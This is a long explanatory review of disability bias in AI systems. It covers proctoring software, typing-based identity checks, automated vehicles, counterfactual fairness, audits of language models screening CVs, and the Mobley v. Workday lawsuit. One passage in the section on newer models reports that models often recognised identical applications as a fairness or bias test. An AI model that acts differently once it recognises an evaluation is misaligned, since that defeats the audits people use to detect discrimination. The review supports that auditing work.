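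*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), a similar study of a language test, found that nationality may affect proctors' decisions but that gender and age do not.

Repeating the Louisville study for disability would be difficult, because a photograph does not show who has a tic disorder or needs to lean in. The errors also have different causes. When the software reports that a dark-skinned student has left the frame, the student is often still there, and a better face detector would fix the mistake. With the student who uses a magnifier, the software detects real movements but wrongly treats them as signs of cheating. A more accurate detector would catch more of her movements without correcting that mistake.

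This second kind of error also affects people who aren't disabled, such as a parent who keeps turning to a small child. Gaze is a weak signal for everyone. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) acknowledges that people may look at arbitrary spots while they think, and that proctors may judge gaze less consistently than plagiarism. For Nadia, who listens to the questions, the direction of her eyes is unrelated to where she gets her answers.

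### How the vendors responded

In December 2020 six US senators wrote to three proctoring companies, ExamSoft, Proctorio and ProctorU. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, they were concerned that the software might flag students with facial tics or muscle reflexes and that proctors were unprepared to accommodate disabled students. All three companies had replied by early January, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported. In its reply, ProctorU promised to help with policies on accessibility and to correct "misconceptions and inaccuracies" about the industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the companies had mostly dismissed the senators' concerns.

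ExamSoft's software flagged more than a third of the nearly 9,000 people who took California's bar exam online in October 2020, according to EFF. Someone has to decide which flags matter, but flagged sessions often go unreviewed. In May 2021 ProctorU stopped selling proctoring that relied on software alone, after finding that colleges reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. *ProctorU ends use of software driven online proctoring* (eCampus News, 2021) reports that an audit at the University of Iowa found a review rate of 14% there.

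ProctorU said in Times Higher Education that using its own proctors left teachers with 85% fewer flagged incidents to review. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells human proctoring, and fewer flags do not by themselves show that the remaining ones are fair. A proctor can dismiss a tic only after recognising it as one, which may require the student to disclose a disability to a stranger. A human proctor also ended the exam of the student with the magnifier.

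### Typing patterns

Some systems check identity by how a person types. They record how long the person holds each key and pauses between keys, then compare later typing with that profile. Binns and Kirkham warn, without giving error rates, that such checks may fail for people with conditions such as oligodactyly (having fewer fingers or toes than usual).

A system that compares people with their own typing profiles can handle an unusual pattern if it is stable, but has more trouble with one that changes. Suppose Joan sets up her profile in a good month, when her average pause is 180 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20 between sessions. The system rejects session averages more than three standard deviations from hers, so it accepts 120 to 240 milliseconds. During a relapse her average rises to 270 and the system locks her out. A wider range would let her in, but would also let in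 more impostors. If she switches to dictation, the system has no typing pauses to compare.

Proctoring software may also flag students for "typing too slowly", according to *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology* in Insight Into Diversity.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, describes a friend with cerebral palsy who travels by pushing a wheelchair backwards with both feet. This is the friend's most efficient way to get around independently, and it is faster than most people walk. But the path can look erratic, and passers-by sometimes grab the chair and push it back onto the pavement.

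In a later talk, *We Count*, Treviranus describes using this scenario in 2015 to test models for guiding automated vehicles. All of them chose to drive through the junction and would have hit the friend. The developers suggested trying again once the models had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users. When Treviranus did so, the models made the same choice "with greater confidence".

A simple calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a model starts out treating every possible share of backward-moving wheelchairs as equally likely. If it then sees n wheelchairs, all moving forwards, it estimates the chance that the next one will move backwards as

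$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

That is 10% after eight wheelchairs and 0.1% after 998. The extra examples all come from people with a different adaptation, so they increase the model's confidence in a prediction that is wrong for this person.

Treviranus has published no data from the tests and does not name the models, so the story illustrates a risk but is little evidence about today's vehicles. Treviranus's group has experimented with removing some of the most typical examples from training data, which would make a model less certain. Treviranus explained at W3C's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Accessibility Research Symposium 2023* that the group is also working on tools that warn when a model is likely to be wrong about a particular person. A vehicle with such a warning could stop for an unfamiliar movement without predicting where the person was going.

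### Capital letters in a loan application

Binns and Kirkham point out that in some lenders' models, correct capitalisation in loan applications is associated with creditworthiness. In general, people who type carelessly may also be more likely to borrow carelessly, but a dyslexic person's mistakes may have nothing to do with whether they repay.

For example, suppose 2% of borrowers who capitalise correctly default, compared with 4% of those who don't, while 2% of dyslexic borrowers default however they write. The model would assign a 4% risk to a dyslexic borrower who made mistakes, twice the true figure. Dyslexic borrowers are a minority, so using capitalisation could still improve the model's overall accuracy. If Petr ran a spelling checker first, the model would assign him a 2% risk. Two people with the same impairment and finances could then get different loan offers because only one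 used a spelling checker. Binns and Kirkham present this as a possibility and do not report testing it on dyslexic borrowers.

### The same person without the disability

All these examples invite the question of how the system would have treated the person if they had not been disabled. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns this question into a definition. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different:

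$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid X=x, A=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

Here a is the person's actual value of the attribute, a′ is the alternative, and x is everything else the analyst knows about them. The arrow means that the analyst sets the attribute to a value and works out what else would change. This requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how the attribute affects the other data.

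The analyst would first subtract the known interface time of 30 minutes from Nadia's observed time of 74 to infer that she needs 44 minutes for the task. The analyst would then replace her interface time with Ben's two minutes, which gives an observed time of 46 minutes and 17 marks for speed. Her total would be 93 instead of 79, so the scoring is unfair to her by this definition.

The calculation assumes that blindness affects only Nadia's interface time. If she had been blind from birth and gained her sight on the morning of the test, she would not be able to read print and would probably do worse. If she had been sighted all her life, she would have gone to different lessons, learned different techniques and perhaps chosen another profession. She might then have answered 30 or 40 questions correctly instead of 38. The definition does not specify which of these versions of Nadia an analyst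 should compare her with.

The difficulty is smaller for some disabled people. Martin lost most of his hearing at 58, so his work since then can be compared with his earlier work, and Joan's bad months can be compared with her good ones. No such comparison is possible for Leila, who was born deaf and grew up with sign language.

In *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, White raises a related problem with a proposal to judge algorithms by how each possible design would affect people's well-being over their lives. Disabled people's circumstances vary so much that evaluators would have to imagine many different lives with little evidence about any of them. The same income can also do less for someone who has to spend part of it overcoming barriers.

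Critics have made much the same objection about race and sex. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that an analyst cannot change a person's race while leaving the rest of their life unchanged, because being Black in America is partly a matter of how schools, employers and the police treat someone. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex in 2020. A Black applicant who had been white from birth might have had a different school, address and work history, just as a sighted Nadia would.

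The best reply is to change something narrower than the attribute. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race or sex by changing what the decision-maker believes about an otherwise identical applicant. This comparison is well defined, and researchers can make it by changing the name on a CV. It also works for disability when the decision-maker learns of the disability by reading about it, as in the cover-letter experiment by Ameri and colleagues.

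It doesn't work for Nadia's speed score, because the model responded to her time and nobody perceived her blindness. Models can also disadvantage Black applicants through features such as their address, which stay the same when the name is changed.

For disability, another limited change is to remove the barrier and leave the impairment as it is. The question is then what Nadia, with the same education and skills, would have scored on an accessible test, and an employer can find out by giving her one. This works only if the accessible version measures the same ability. For example, if a question asks applicants to find a fault in a circuit diagram, the employer has to decide whether the job requires reading the diagram by sight or only understanding the circuit.

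## Language models screening job candidates: disability compared with race and gender

Some employers now screen CVs with language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. When an employer knows of a disability only from a line of text, a researcher can change that line and leave the rest of the application the same. The researcher can change the stated race or gender in the same way and test a model on thousands of CVs, so these experiments can compare the three attributes directly on the same task.

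### One block of text in 70,800 pairs of CVs

The largest experiment covers 177 occupations that make up nearly half of US employment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, built 100 CVs for each occupation from public labour-market data. They made eight versions of each CV, which differed only in a short block of text giving the candidate's gender (male or female), race (white or Black) and disability status (disability reported or not).

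Each of 29 models then compared 400 pairs of CVs per occupation, 70,800 in total, and had to pick one candidate from each pair. The two CVs always came from different profiles, so the candidates also differed in education, work experience, grades or skills. A regression separated the effects. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_1 G+\beta_2 R+\beta_3 D+\gamma\cdot Q+\lambda\,O$$

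Here p is the probability that the model picks the first candidate of a pair over the second. G, R and D are the differences between the two in gender, race and disability, Q is the difference in their qualifications, and O is the order in which the model saw the CVs. Each coefficient β measures the effect of an attribute when everything else is equal. The coefficient for disability was −0.066 across the 20 models trained to follow instructions. Since e^(−0.066) is 0.94, these models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. They selected women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

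Between two equally qualified candidates, a 6% penalty means the disabled candidate is chosen about 48% of the time. The penalty is worth about half a year of education or less than seven weeks of work experience. A selection-rate ratio of 0.94 would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between the effects of race, gender and disability, so the three effects add up. A disabled Black woman would be 14% more likely to be selected than an equally qualified white man without a disability. A disabled white man would be 23% less likely to be selected than an equally qualified Black woman without a disability.

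The 20 models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo-3. All of them favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the disability effect varied from model to model. An employer therefore can't assume that its model penalises disabled candidates by the average amount, or at all.

The penalty was also larger for candidates without any work experience, at 11%, than for those with some, at about 7%. Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who lacks information about a person relies more on assumptions about their group. Women's advantage also shrank when the CV showed no work experience, from 15% to 10%.

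### Before and after alignment training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on selected examples to follow instructions and human norms. This second step is called alignment training. Wang and colleagues had both versions of ten models. The table shows how much more or less often each group was selected by those ten models before and after alignment training, by all 20 aligned models, and by human employers.

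| | Ten models before alignment | The same models after alignment | All 20 aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +2% | +10% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −6% | −41% |

The disability coefficient went from −0.035 to −0.087, which Wang and colleagues report as a 152% increase in the penalty. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by about 400%.

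However, alignment also changed how the models treated qualifications. Before it, their choices were close to random, and education or experience made little difference. Alignment increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. If the penalty had grown in proportion to those weights, it would have reached 11% to 14% instead of 8%. Before alignment, being disabled reduced a candidate's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, compared with 0.9 fewer years afterwards.

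So alignment may have magnified an existing bias by making the models more decisive in general, while also offsetting part of that bias. The cause may lie in the original training text as well as the alignment data, so a fix may need to address both. The disadvantage for a disabled applicant with an equally qualified rival still grew from 3% to 8%.

### The comparison with human employers

The figures for human employers come from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments between 2005 and 2020, in which researchers sent out fictitious job applications. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive replies than equally qualified applicants without a disability. The gap in the experiment by Ameri and colleagues was smaller, at 26%, but still several times the models' average.

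On these numbers, an applicant who states a disability would do better with a typical language model than with a typical human recruiter. But the tasks were different. An employer could reply to everyone or nobody, while the models had to choose exactly one of two candidates. The human experiments also took place in several countries and described disabilities in various ways, whereas the models saw only a statement that the candidate reported a disability.

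### How far the training data explain the penalty

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the alignment data of Olmo-3, the only family of models in the experiment whose training data are fully public. They used another language model to classify 110,295 example conversations about safety, and checked samples of the classifications by hand. Disability came up in 4.6% of the conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%.

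The differences were larger for conversations that did more than mention a group. Conversations about how people in a group are or should be treated were 22% less common for disability than for gender, and 33% less common than for race. For conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, the differences were 34% and 40%.

The counts are measured, but their link to the penalty is an interpretation. A shortage of conversations about disability could explain why alignment helped disabled candidates less than it helped women or Black candidates, but not why it left them worse off than before. Safety conversations made up only about 5% of the examples in this dataset, and the developers of the other models may have used a different mix. A direct test would be to add conversations about disability, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

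Wang and colleagues also examined the larger Olmo-3 model's internal calculations to measure how strongly changing one label on a CV pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. At the last step, alignment had strengthened the push for women and Black candidates and slightly weakened it for disabled candidates. The last step almost directly determines the answer, so this result confirms the pattern but doesn't show where it came from.

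Two of their other explanations are historical. US civil rights law covered race and sex decades before it gave disability comparable protection, and researchers have run far fewer hiring experiments on disability. They also suggest that the norm that identity should make no difference suits race and gender better than disability, because a disabled person may need an employer to do something differently. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

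### Declining to answer

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* tested whether declining to answer an employer's question about disability affects a language model's choice of job candidate. In each trial, the model had to choose between three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One had answered yes to the question, one had answered no and one had declined to answer. The experiment covered 16 occupations, chosen because disabled and non-disabled people work in them at similar rates.

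All five models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2) most often chose the candidate who said they had no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. To know whether declining was safer than disclosing, an applicant would need to know which model the employer used.

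The models' explanations often linked disability with a need for accommodations. One reason Mistral gave for choosing a candidate without a disability was that he "has built a career without needing accommodations". Such explanations show which stereotypes a model can produce, but they may not reflect how it reached its choice.

The three candidates were identical apart from this answer, so even a very weak preference could have decided every trial, and the results don't show how much declining would matter among applicants with different qualifications. Within each trial, all three candidates gave the same answers about race and gender, so this comparison can't show whether declining to answer about disability hurts a candidate more than declining to answer about other attributes.

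The penalty would also affect applicants who aren't disabled but decline to answer on principle. An employer can avoid the problem by keeping the answers away from the model, just as federal contractors had to keep answers to Form CC-305 confidential. That would not help applicants whose CVs mention a disability.

### How results vary by disability

In an earlier experiment, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested disabilities that appear in a CV indirectly. They took the real CV of a computer science student and made six enhanced versions by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation, all related to disability. They then asked GPT-4 to rank each enhanced CV against the original ten times. The enhanced CVs contained extra achievements, so an unbiased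 system should have ranked them first every time.

GPT-4 did so in only 15 of 60 trials. The last column shows the results for a customised version designed to reduce the bias.

| Disability mentioned | Enhanced CV ranked first by GPT-4 | Enhanced CV ranked first by customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
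| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In separate checks, GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. Its explanations often described candidates with disability-related awards as having a narrower research focus, although their research was identical. It also described the candidate with autism-related items as having less leadership experience, even though that CV had an additional leadership award.

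With ten trials per version, only the largest differences between disabilities are informative. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between autism and blindness about 3% of the time, and there are 15 pairs of conditions to compare. The experiment also used only one person's CV and one job. Still, the results suggest that a test using only the word "disability" could miss a stronger bias against people with a particular condition.

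### Stereotypes about disabilities and jobs

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a later audit, examined what models write about disabled candidates. Six models (Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2) generated 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discussed a candidate for a job as a software developer or schoolteacher. The candidate was blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste.

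The researchers defined eight kinds of harmful wording, such as treating a disabled person as less capable or valuing them mainly as a symbol of diversity. They labelled 165 conversations by hand and used GPT-5 to label the rest. At least one kind of harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of them.

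The wording depended on the disability. Conversations about blind candidates focused on whether assistive technology would let them do the job, while those about autistic candidates often described them as having exceptional concentration or pattern recognition. The wording also depended on the occupation. The models were more likely to present a disabled teacher as an inspiration to pupils. Phutane and colleagues link this to stronger social expectations of people in jobs that serve the community.

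These stereotypes could plausibly make selection rates vary too, because a model may associate each disability with different strengths and weaknesses, and each job calls for different abilities. But Phutane and colleagues measured wording and did not report who would have got the job. Flattering stereotypes may not help candidates, since the CV with autism-related items never came first in Glazko's trials with GPT-4.

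Wang and colleagues measured selection by occupation. The disability penalty did not depend significantly on an occupation's pay or size, but it was larger where disabled workers are more common. For an occupation with average pay and size, their regression implies a penalty of about 4% where disabled workers are least common and 9% where they are most common. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and the cause is unclear. The US data on disabled workers cover broad groups of occupations, so the figure for any single occupation is approximate.

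### Disability combined with gender and caste

In the conversations generated for Phutane and colleagues, candidates were treated as inspirational, as superhuman or as tokens, three kinds of harm that could apply to any marginalised identity. These harms were 10% to 51% more common when a disabled candidate was also a woman, transgender or Dalit, a member of a group that India's caste system has historically confined to stigmatised work. They were only 6% more common when the disabled candidate also had a dominant identity, such as being a man or a Brahmin. In some conversations, the managers recommended a disabled Dalit candidate for their resilience or for the government incentives that hiring them might bring.

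This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the effects of disability, race and gender simply add together, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can select a disabled woman more often than a disabled man while describing her mainly as a contribution to diversity.

Every profile in the audit that specified a gender or caste also specified a disability, so the audit can't show whether disability leads to more harmful wording than gender or caste does on its own. Evidence on whether caste affects selection is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which changing the names in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect.

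Mentioning a disability can also change what a model assumes about a person's other characteristics. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Ministral families questions that mentioned one of nine types of disability or none, and asked them to guess the gender, income, education and background of the person asking. The most responsive model gave a definite guess 97% of the time, although the questions offered little basis for one.

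The models' guesses about gender varied with the type of disability. Llama 3.3 guessed that the person was male only 15% of the time when a question mentioned a sensory processing or cognitive disorder, although the models more often guessed male when no disability was mentioned. Guesses moved back towards male when the question mentioned a learning disorder. These results suggest that adding a disability to a CV that does not state gender might also change the gender a model assumes, although this was not a hiring test. The measured effect would then combine the effects of disability and assumed gender. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by stating gender and race in every CV.

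### An attempted remedy

Glazko and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4's bias without programming. They used OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT to build a version instructed to avoid bias against disabled people, follow the principles of disability justice and show a commitment to diversity. This version ranked the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 trials, up from 15.

The same instructions raised the result for deafness from one to nine but left the result for depression at two. Only the improvements for deafness and for disability in general were statistically significant on their own. If the pattern held up in larger tests, it would support Trewin's point about diversity, because a correction that works for one disability might not work for another.

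A later review for the UK government, the Institute for Employment Studies' *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026), lists inclusive AI prompts among the methods that can reduce recruiters' bias. It found no evidence that these methods lead employers to hire more disabled people, but it had only 15 studies of moderate or high quality for all the methods it considered.

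### Newer models and the problem of names

Results for race and gender have changed considerably between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 by changing only the name on an application. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most also favoured women, but GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

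In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested still newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Across 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage, they found no difference by race or gender that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

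Neither study tested disability, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias in hiring models as underexamined. Wang and colleagues tested the newest models in the disability experiments, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are now more than a year old. Given how much the racial gap has changed, the 6% penalty they found may not apply to current models.

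These newer studies use names to suggest an applicant's race or gender without drawing attention to it. This method would not work for disability, because no name suggests that a person is deaf or has multiple sclerosis. The researcher has to mention the disability or something closely connected with it, which can make the purpose of the test obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models usually identified a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, the models volunteered this answer only 2% of the time.

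The CVs in Wang and colleagues' experiment also differed in quality, which may have helped disguise its purpose, but each one contained an explicit statement about disability. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier research in which models responded more favourably to an identity when it was stated explicitly than when it was conveyed indirectly. If that holds for disability, the models' penalty could be larger when an applicant only hints at a disability, for example by mentioning volunteer work for a charity for people with epilepsy.

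The task given to a model can distort results for any attribute. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that when models had to choose between two CVs, the selection-rate ratio of 0.39 came from the CVs' format and order, not from bias. Wang and colleagues also made models choose, but they randomised the order and found that the order had no significant effect.

### What a stated disability leaves out

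Wang and colleagues used the same line for every disabled candidate, so we can't tell from the 6% penalty how the models would treat particular disabilities. If the CVs named each condition, as they did in Glazko and colleagues' study, the models might rank Leila, Martin, Joan and Petr all slightly lower, or only one of them much lower.

The experiment also keeps the rest of the CV the same to isolate the effect of stating a disability, but in real life a disability can affect the rest of the CV too. Suppose Joan missed a year of work because of her multiple sclerosis. In the regression, a candidate with one year less work experience is 41% less likely to be selected than an otherwise identical rival. If Joan also states her disability, her disadvantage rises to about 44%. Nearly all of it comes from the missing year, which would count against her even if she never mentioned her illness.

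Adaptation is missing for the same reason. A CV contains no response times, speech or eye movements, so a model that treats a stated disability fairly could still give Nadia a low score on a timed test. Under-disclosure doesn't affect the results either, because the researchers decide which candidates are disabled. They therefore avoid the missing labels that hamper audits of real employers, but learn nothing about people who don't disclose a disability.

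Results on race in these experiments can be very different from those in real hiring. Most of the language models in Wang and colleagues' experiment favoured Black candidates. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, however, describes a study of 4 million applications that one company's screening tool had assessed for 150 employers. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each job separately and found that 26% of Black applicants had applied for jobs where the tool recommended Black applicants at too low a rate.

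The two findings are compatible. The deployed tool was a different system, and its real applicants differed in more than their stated race. When the researchers combined all the jobs, the disparity disappeared because low rates for some jobs cancelled out high rates for others. A similar analysis for disability would need reliable disability labels and enough disabled applicants for each job.

### Equal treatment and adjustments

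*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* states the standard behind most of these experiments, which is that a model should be neutral about disability when candidates have the same qualifications. Researchers apply the same test to race and gender, and it is sensible for a choice between two CVs. Ranking a candidate lower simply because she is deaf is unfair, even if the ranking is described as a prediction about accommodations.

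Neutrality is not enough for the rest of the hiring process, though. Suppose Leila writes in her application that she will need a sign-language interpreter at the interview. A system that treated her like everyone else might invite her to a telephone interview with no interpreter. A fair system would ignore the request when ranking her but act on it when arranging the interview. A system rarely has to use information about race or gender for one decision and ignore it for another.

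None of these experiments included a request for an adjustment. A researcher could add one to half of the CVs and check whether the candidates' rankings change and whether the system passes the request on. The researcher could also vary the request, since a model might treat a request for an interpreter at one interview differently from a request for a permanent change in working hours.

An employer's discussion of adjustments can be hard to judge. Phutane and colleagues classify an offer of help as harmful if the candidate has not expressed a need for it. In one conversation, for example, an imaginary manager proposes a dedicated assistant for a disabled candidate. Booking the interpreter that Leila asked for would not count as harmful. But Joan might not mention that she tires by noon, and an interviewer who avoided the subject could schedule her for late afternoon. The employer could ask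 every candidate what arrangements they need and keep the answers out of the ranking.

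## Mobley v. Workday: disability claims in an AI hiring lawsuit

Unlike the CV experiments, *Mobley v. Workday* involves real job seekers. They allege that one company's hiring software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability, so the same lawyers have to make a case for each characteristic against the same tools. Derek Mobley filed the lawsuit in federal court in California in February 2023. Workday's software lets employers collect and sort job applications. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024.

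### The plaintiffs' account of the software

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched work he was already doing there as a contractor.

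The lawsuit now challenges three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from a job posting and an application, then gives a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday gained both when it bought HiredScore in 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so that it favors applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this and says that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

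Some employers also required Mobley to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests.

### Disparate impact

The claims still in the case allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin listed three requirements: a significant disparity affecting a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. Lin dismissed claims of intentional discrimination by race and age because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims over race,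 age and disability to proceed.

Lin also ruled that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. This ruling helps every claim equally. Here, as in the rest of the order, Lin took Mobley's allegations as true and decided only whether they were plausible.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The order does not prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

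Lin accepted Mobley's run of rejections as enough to suggest a disparity at this early stage. The run is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. Employers made about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024, or 7.6% of applications. If each application had that chance of success, 100 in a row would fail with probability 0.924¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 2,700. But the odds vary greatly between jobs and applicants, and people who keep getting rejected submit the most applications, so long runs of rejections will be fairly common among them. The run also can't show which characteristic was responsible, because Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. Separating the effects of the three requires data on many applicants.

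### How each characteristic could reach the software

| Characteristic | How the plaintiffs say software can pick it up | Progress of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Race | College, zip code, membership of certain groups | Proceeding for Black applicants since July 2024 |
| Sex | Patterns in employers' existing staff | Added after a request in November 2025 |
| Age | Year of graduation, length of work history | Preliminarily certified as a collective action in May 2025 |
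| Disability (depression and anxiety) | Personality tests and assessments | Proceeding since July 2024 |
| Disability (cancer and asthma) | Medical leave, employment gaps, signs of treatment and recovery | Dismissed in March 2026, allowed to proceed in June 2026 |

Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could detect Mobley's race and age. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. It contains no similar sign of depression, so his disability claim relied on the tests.

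The age claim has advanced furthest. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin preliminarily allowed it to proceed as a collective action, which lets people in a similar position opt in to the lawsuit. Among the federal laws in this case, only the age law uses this procedure. Lin reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40, even though the plaintiffs had different qualifications and applied to different employers. The standard at that stage was low, and Workday could later ask Lin to reverse the decision.

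The age claims also faced a legal objection that the disability claims did not. Workday argued that the age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin also refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately.

### The claim over cancer and asthma

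Jill Hughes, one of three named plaintiffs who joined Mobley later, is a cancer survivor with asthma. In March 2026 Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim because the plaintiffs had made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, according to HR Dive (2026). A personality test might plausibly reveal depression, but not asthma. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that screening tools would reveal either of Hughes's conditions, although an application often gives enough information to guess someone's race, age or gender.

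Lin let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. They then alleged that Workday's tools take into account interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which they said often accompany conditions such as cancer and asthma. In June 2026 Lin allowed the claim to proceed.

That ruling was narrow. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday had objected to the proxies as a new theory the court had not authorised, and that Lin decided the permission to amend covered them. Lin did not find that the tools use these proxies or that they harmed Hughes.

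In the same order, Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination as an Asian American, because the earlier race claims covered only Black applicants and the plaintiffs had not asked to add this one. So a race claim brought for one group may not cover another. But this dismissal was procedural, while the first version of Hughes's claim failed because it did not explain how the software could affect someone with a physical disability.

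### Gaps and medical leave as proxies

Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race, age or disability. This approach is a version of fairness through unawareness. Even if Workday's statement is true, a disparate-impact claim could succeed because it concerns the tools' effects. Experts cited by the California television station KEYT say that a hiring tool that learns from the CVs of existing staff can become biased without any instruction to favour a group. For example, if few of an employer's staff have taken a year off, a model could learn to score unbroken work histories higher without identifying anyone as ill.

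The proxy theory is so far only an allegation about Workday's tools. Workday describes Candidate Skills Match as a comparison of skills. A year away for cancer treatment could lower the rating if it gives credit for recent or continuous experience, but would not change it if the rating ignores dates. An expert with access to the tool could test this by submitting CVs that are identical except for the gap.

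That experiment would show whether a gap matters, but not how much it harms disabled applicants as a group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 100 of them disabled, and a tool rejects everyone with a long employment gap and recommends a fifth of the rest:

| | Applicants | With a long gap | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 100 | 30 | 14 | 14% |
| Not disabled | 900 | 135 | 153 | 17% |

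The selection-rate ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though the tool rejected every disabled applicant with a long gap. It also rejected 135 people who aren't disabled. If many of them are mothers who stayed at home with young children, the same practice could support a sex discrimination claim.

Graduation year is a much more complete proxy for age than an employment gap is for disability. A tool that rejected everyone who graduated before 2008 would exclude most graduates over 40, and the disparity would be obvious. A Morehouse degree, like an employment gap, identifies only a small part of the group, since most Black applicants went elsewhere. But an employer would find it hard to explain a penalty for Morehouse graduates except by race or sex, while it could defend a preference for continuous work as a preference for experience.

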